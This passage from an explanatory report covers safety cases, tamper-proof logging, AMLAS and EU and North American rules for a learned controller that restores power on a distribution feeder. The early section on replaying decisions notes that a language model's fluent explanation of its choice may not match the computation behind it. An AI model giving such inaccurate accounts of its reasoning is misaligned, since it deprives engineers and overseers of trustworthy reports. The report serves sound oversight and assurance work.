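The system should also keep these records for decisions not to act, and synchronise the clocks of all its devices. The log should be stored on a separate machine, where the controller can add entries but cannot edit existing ones. The log needs little storage. A snapshot of 2,000 measurements takes about 32 kilobytes, so 500 plans a day would need roughly 16 megabytes.

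The hardest question to answer is why the controller chose a particular plan. A language model can write a fluent explanation of its choice, but the explanation may not match the computation that produced it. An engineer can get better evidence by replaying the decision, which means loading the recorded inputs, changing one of them and running the controller again. If reversing a single fault indicator changes the plan for feeder A, the plan depended on that indicator. With a randomised model, the engineer needs to repeat each run perhaps 50 times and compare how often each plan appears.

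A utility can test its logs before it needs them to investigate an accident. Someone picks a past decision at random and gives an engineer from outside the project one day to reconstruct it from the logs without the vendor's help. If the engineer fails, the utility has a reason to delay the next stage of deployment.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It contains claims about the system, evidence (tests, proofs and records), and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

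Suppose the claim is that the controller cannot close a switch onto a tagged section, and the evidence is a computer check of all 1,024 combinations of the gate's inputs. The check supports the claim only if every closing command passes through the gate and the tags reach the gate correctly. Those assumptions need their own evidence, but people often overlook them because the proof is so convincing.

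A known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want them to succeed. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because those preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A good case therefore states, beside each claim, what would undermine it.

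AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) extends this approach to learned components. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It divides the work into six stages, each producing part of the argument. The examples apply these stages to feeder A.

| AMLAS stage | What the developer must justify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which safety requirements depend on the learned component | The controller chooses a plan; the gate enforces tags |
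| Requirements | The performance and robustness that the component needs | At most one unsound plan in 100, even with one failed indicator |
| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Faults on every section, in storms and at peak load |
| Learning | The choice of model and how the developers trained it | A record of the versions they tried and rejected |
| Verification | That the component meets its requirements on data the developers did not use | 300 unseen faults, chosen by a separate team |
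| Deployment | That it still works inside the whole system | Inputs outside the training range trigger the fallback |

AMLAS's main addition is to make data and training part of the safety argument. A conventional case might report that a controller passed its tests, but AMLAS also requires the developer to show that the training data included the conditions the controller will meet and that the test data stayed separate from the training data.

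AMLAS doesn't set a failure target or specify how much evidence is enough. It is designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and a 2025 extension called AMLAS-RL adapts it to reinforcement learning. AMLAS fits commercial language models badly because their developers rarely disclose the training data in detail, so a utility could not complete the data stage. The safety case for an agent built on such a model has to rest mostly on the gate and the envelope.

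### A case for feeder A

In a compact safety case for the earlier example, the top claim is that version 4 of the controller can restore feeder A without human approval during 2027, while energising a damaged line in at most 1 in 10,000 sequences and overloading a healthy feeder in at most 1 in 1,000.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot close onto a section with a tag, fallen-line report or fire restriction | Check of all 1,024 gate inputs; tests with each source offline | Some commands can bypass the gate |
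| It very rarely energises damage that nobody has reported | Error rate in locating past faults; a second estimate from the relay | Both estimates use the same wrong line record |
| Feeder B stays within its rating, and protection still works | Load and fault-current studies for every permitted arrangement; audit of the 600 A rating | The studies omit a likely event |
| Its plans are usually sound | 300 clean trials on unseen faults; a year of silent running | The trials used another version, or a simulator that omits common faults |
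| If it stops partway, the grid can wait for the fallback | Deliberate failures at each step; timed handovers | Operators respond more slowly in a real storm |

Assumed numbers can illustrate the subclaim about unreported damage. Suppose the software locates the fault wrongly in 1 sequence in 200, and 1 in 10 of those errors would lead the controller to energise a damaged line. The controller would then energise a damaged line in 1 sequence in 2,000, five times the target rate. If the relay's own estimate of the distance to the fault exposes nine in ten of these errors, the rate falls to 1 in 20,000. The safety case also needs evidence for the nine-in-ten figure. Showing with 95% confidence that the relay's estimate exposes at least nine in ten would take 29 such errors in a row with none missed, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

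The subclaim about feeder B fails as the example stands, because losing its 60 A solar plant after the transfer would raise the load from 590 A to 650 A. With 240 A allowed for the returning customers, feeder B must start at no more than 300 A to survive that loss:

$$I_B + 240 + 60 \le 600$$

The evening peak tightens the limit further. Suppose demand grows by 12% after the returning customers' extra demand has faded. The condition becomes

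$$1.12\,(I_B + 200) + 60 \le 600$$

which allows about 280 A. The utility can narrow the envelope so that the controller acts alone only below that figure, and an operator decides in the remaining cases. It could also let the controller cut feeder B's load if the solar plant trips, but that would be a new action with its own row in the case.

A safety case is probably most useful for revealing problems that separate checks miss. Each earlier check tested one piece of the design, and the transfer looked acceptable at 590 A. Together, the results show that the controller should be allowed to do less than its designers requested. Programmed FLISR carries most of the same risks, so a utility that writes such a case may also find flaws in the automation it already runs.

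### Who has to accept the case

At present, a utility generally doesn't need an outside body to accept its safety case before it switches the controller on. The utility accepts the case itself, usually through its engineering and operations managers. It would be sensible for someone outside the project to sign the case, after a review by people who gain nothing from approval.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty. It classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in supplying electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component and postponed the duties for high-risk AI. A safety component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or be one whose failure would endanger health and safety. AI used only for efficiency, convenience or automation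 unrelated to safety does not count.

Describing a restoration controller as a tool for faster service shouldn't exclude it from the definition, because a failure could energise a fallen line. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a trade report, reads the definition as covering AI for load distribution, grid stability and switching. It is less clear whether a controller behind a verified gate counts, since a vendor could argue that the gate prevents any dangerous failure. The European Commission's guidelines on classification might settle this, but they were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

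Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, sets out the old and new dates.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in listed uses, including electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI intended for public authorities | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2030 |

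From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk grid controller to manage its risks, document it, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. The network operator's duties, as listed by Bayern Innovativ, include supervising the system with qualified staff, reporting serious incidents and archiving records. The Act does not require a person to approve each action, so a controller may lawfully act without approval if people can monitor and stop it.

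The provider will also assess its own compliance. Among the listed uses, the Act currently involves outside assessors only for biometric systems such as face recognition. A utility that buys a controller will therefore receive the provider's declaration of compliance, but the Act will not require an independent body to have tested the controller.

A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a controller before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change to the design. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining is such a change. If it isn't, a vendor could retrain a controller to behave completely differently and stay exempt. A utility can protect itself either way by writing its own change control into the contract.

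The European Union's AI Act also requires a provider that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model to have a written agreement with the supplier, covering the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Providers may test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them if they follow a testing plan, and such a test could be a trial on a few feeders. European rules on cyber-security and the resilience of critical infrastructure still apply.

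In North America, NERC's mandatory standards cover the high-voltage grid and mostly leave out local distribution. A learned controller that qualified as a remedial action scheme would need the reliability coordinator's review under PRC-012-2. NERC's cyber-security standards require utilities to track and authorise software changes on important control systems and to manage risks from suppliers. These standards protect against tampering, but a controller that complied with all of them could still choose a dangerous switching plan. NERC also requires operators in certain transmission control-room posts to pass a certification exam, but it has no equivalent exam for software that does part of their job.

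State commissions regulate most local distribution in the United States. They approve spending, set reliability targets and investigate outages, but do not normally approve control software in advance. New York's Public Service Commission went further than most on 17 September 2026, when it ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and disclose the policies that govern it. Utilities must also report twice a year and specify whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

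The commission's concerns include invented outputs, configuration errors, cyber-attacks and brittleness, according to Utility Dive. The commission will compare the utilities' procedures with common AI governance frameworks. The order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set, which could arguably include programmed FLISR. So far, utilities and regulators have mentioned using AI for inspection, outage prediction, customer service and freeing up connection capacity, none of which involves switching live equipment. Regulators will learn from an inventory where AI is in use, but not whether any particular controller is safe, because the order calls for policies rather than a safety case.

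None of these rules requires a utility to set a numerical failure target for a learned controller on a local feeder, or to have an independent engineer review the controller. They also don't specifically require the utility to test the controller with false data, check protection in every grid arrangement the controller can create, limit what a fleet of copies can switch at once, or measure how long a handover to operators takes. General duties to protect workers and the public do apply, and a court or regulator might decide after an accident that they implied some of these steps, but it would be much better to state the requirements beforehand.

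### Whether a dedicated certification would help

The case for certification is strongest for small utilities. A rural cooperative with five engineers cannot examine a neural network, and 50 such utilities would duplicate work by examining the same product separately. A certification body could employ specialists, demand training records that vendors refuse to individual customers, and collect failure reports from every user. It could also suspend a faulty version everywhere at once. The industry already accepts certification for people, as the exam for transmission operators shows.

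The main objection to certification is that much of the danger lies outside the product. Wrong phase records, overstated ratings and relays that cannot detect distant faults are problems with individual feeders. A laboratory certificate covers none of them, and a utility might use it as a reason to skip its own studies. Certification could also discourage updates, including security patches, if each one needed a new review. Assessors would also lack an agreed method because, according to the draft international standard for safety software, nobody has identified adequate methods for its most difficult class of AI.

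The balance of these arguments depends on which part of the system the certificate covers. Certifying the learned controller would be premature, because a certificate would imply more knowledge of its behaviour than current tests and proofs provide. A gate is small, rarely changes and can be verified with established methods, so certifying one is feasible now. Each utility would still have to write the safety case for its own feeders, and an independent engineer could review it much as a reliability coordinator reviews a remedial action scheme. For local FLISR, that review could be short when the worst permitted action affects a few hundred customers, but it should always cover the danger to people near the line.
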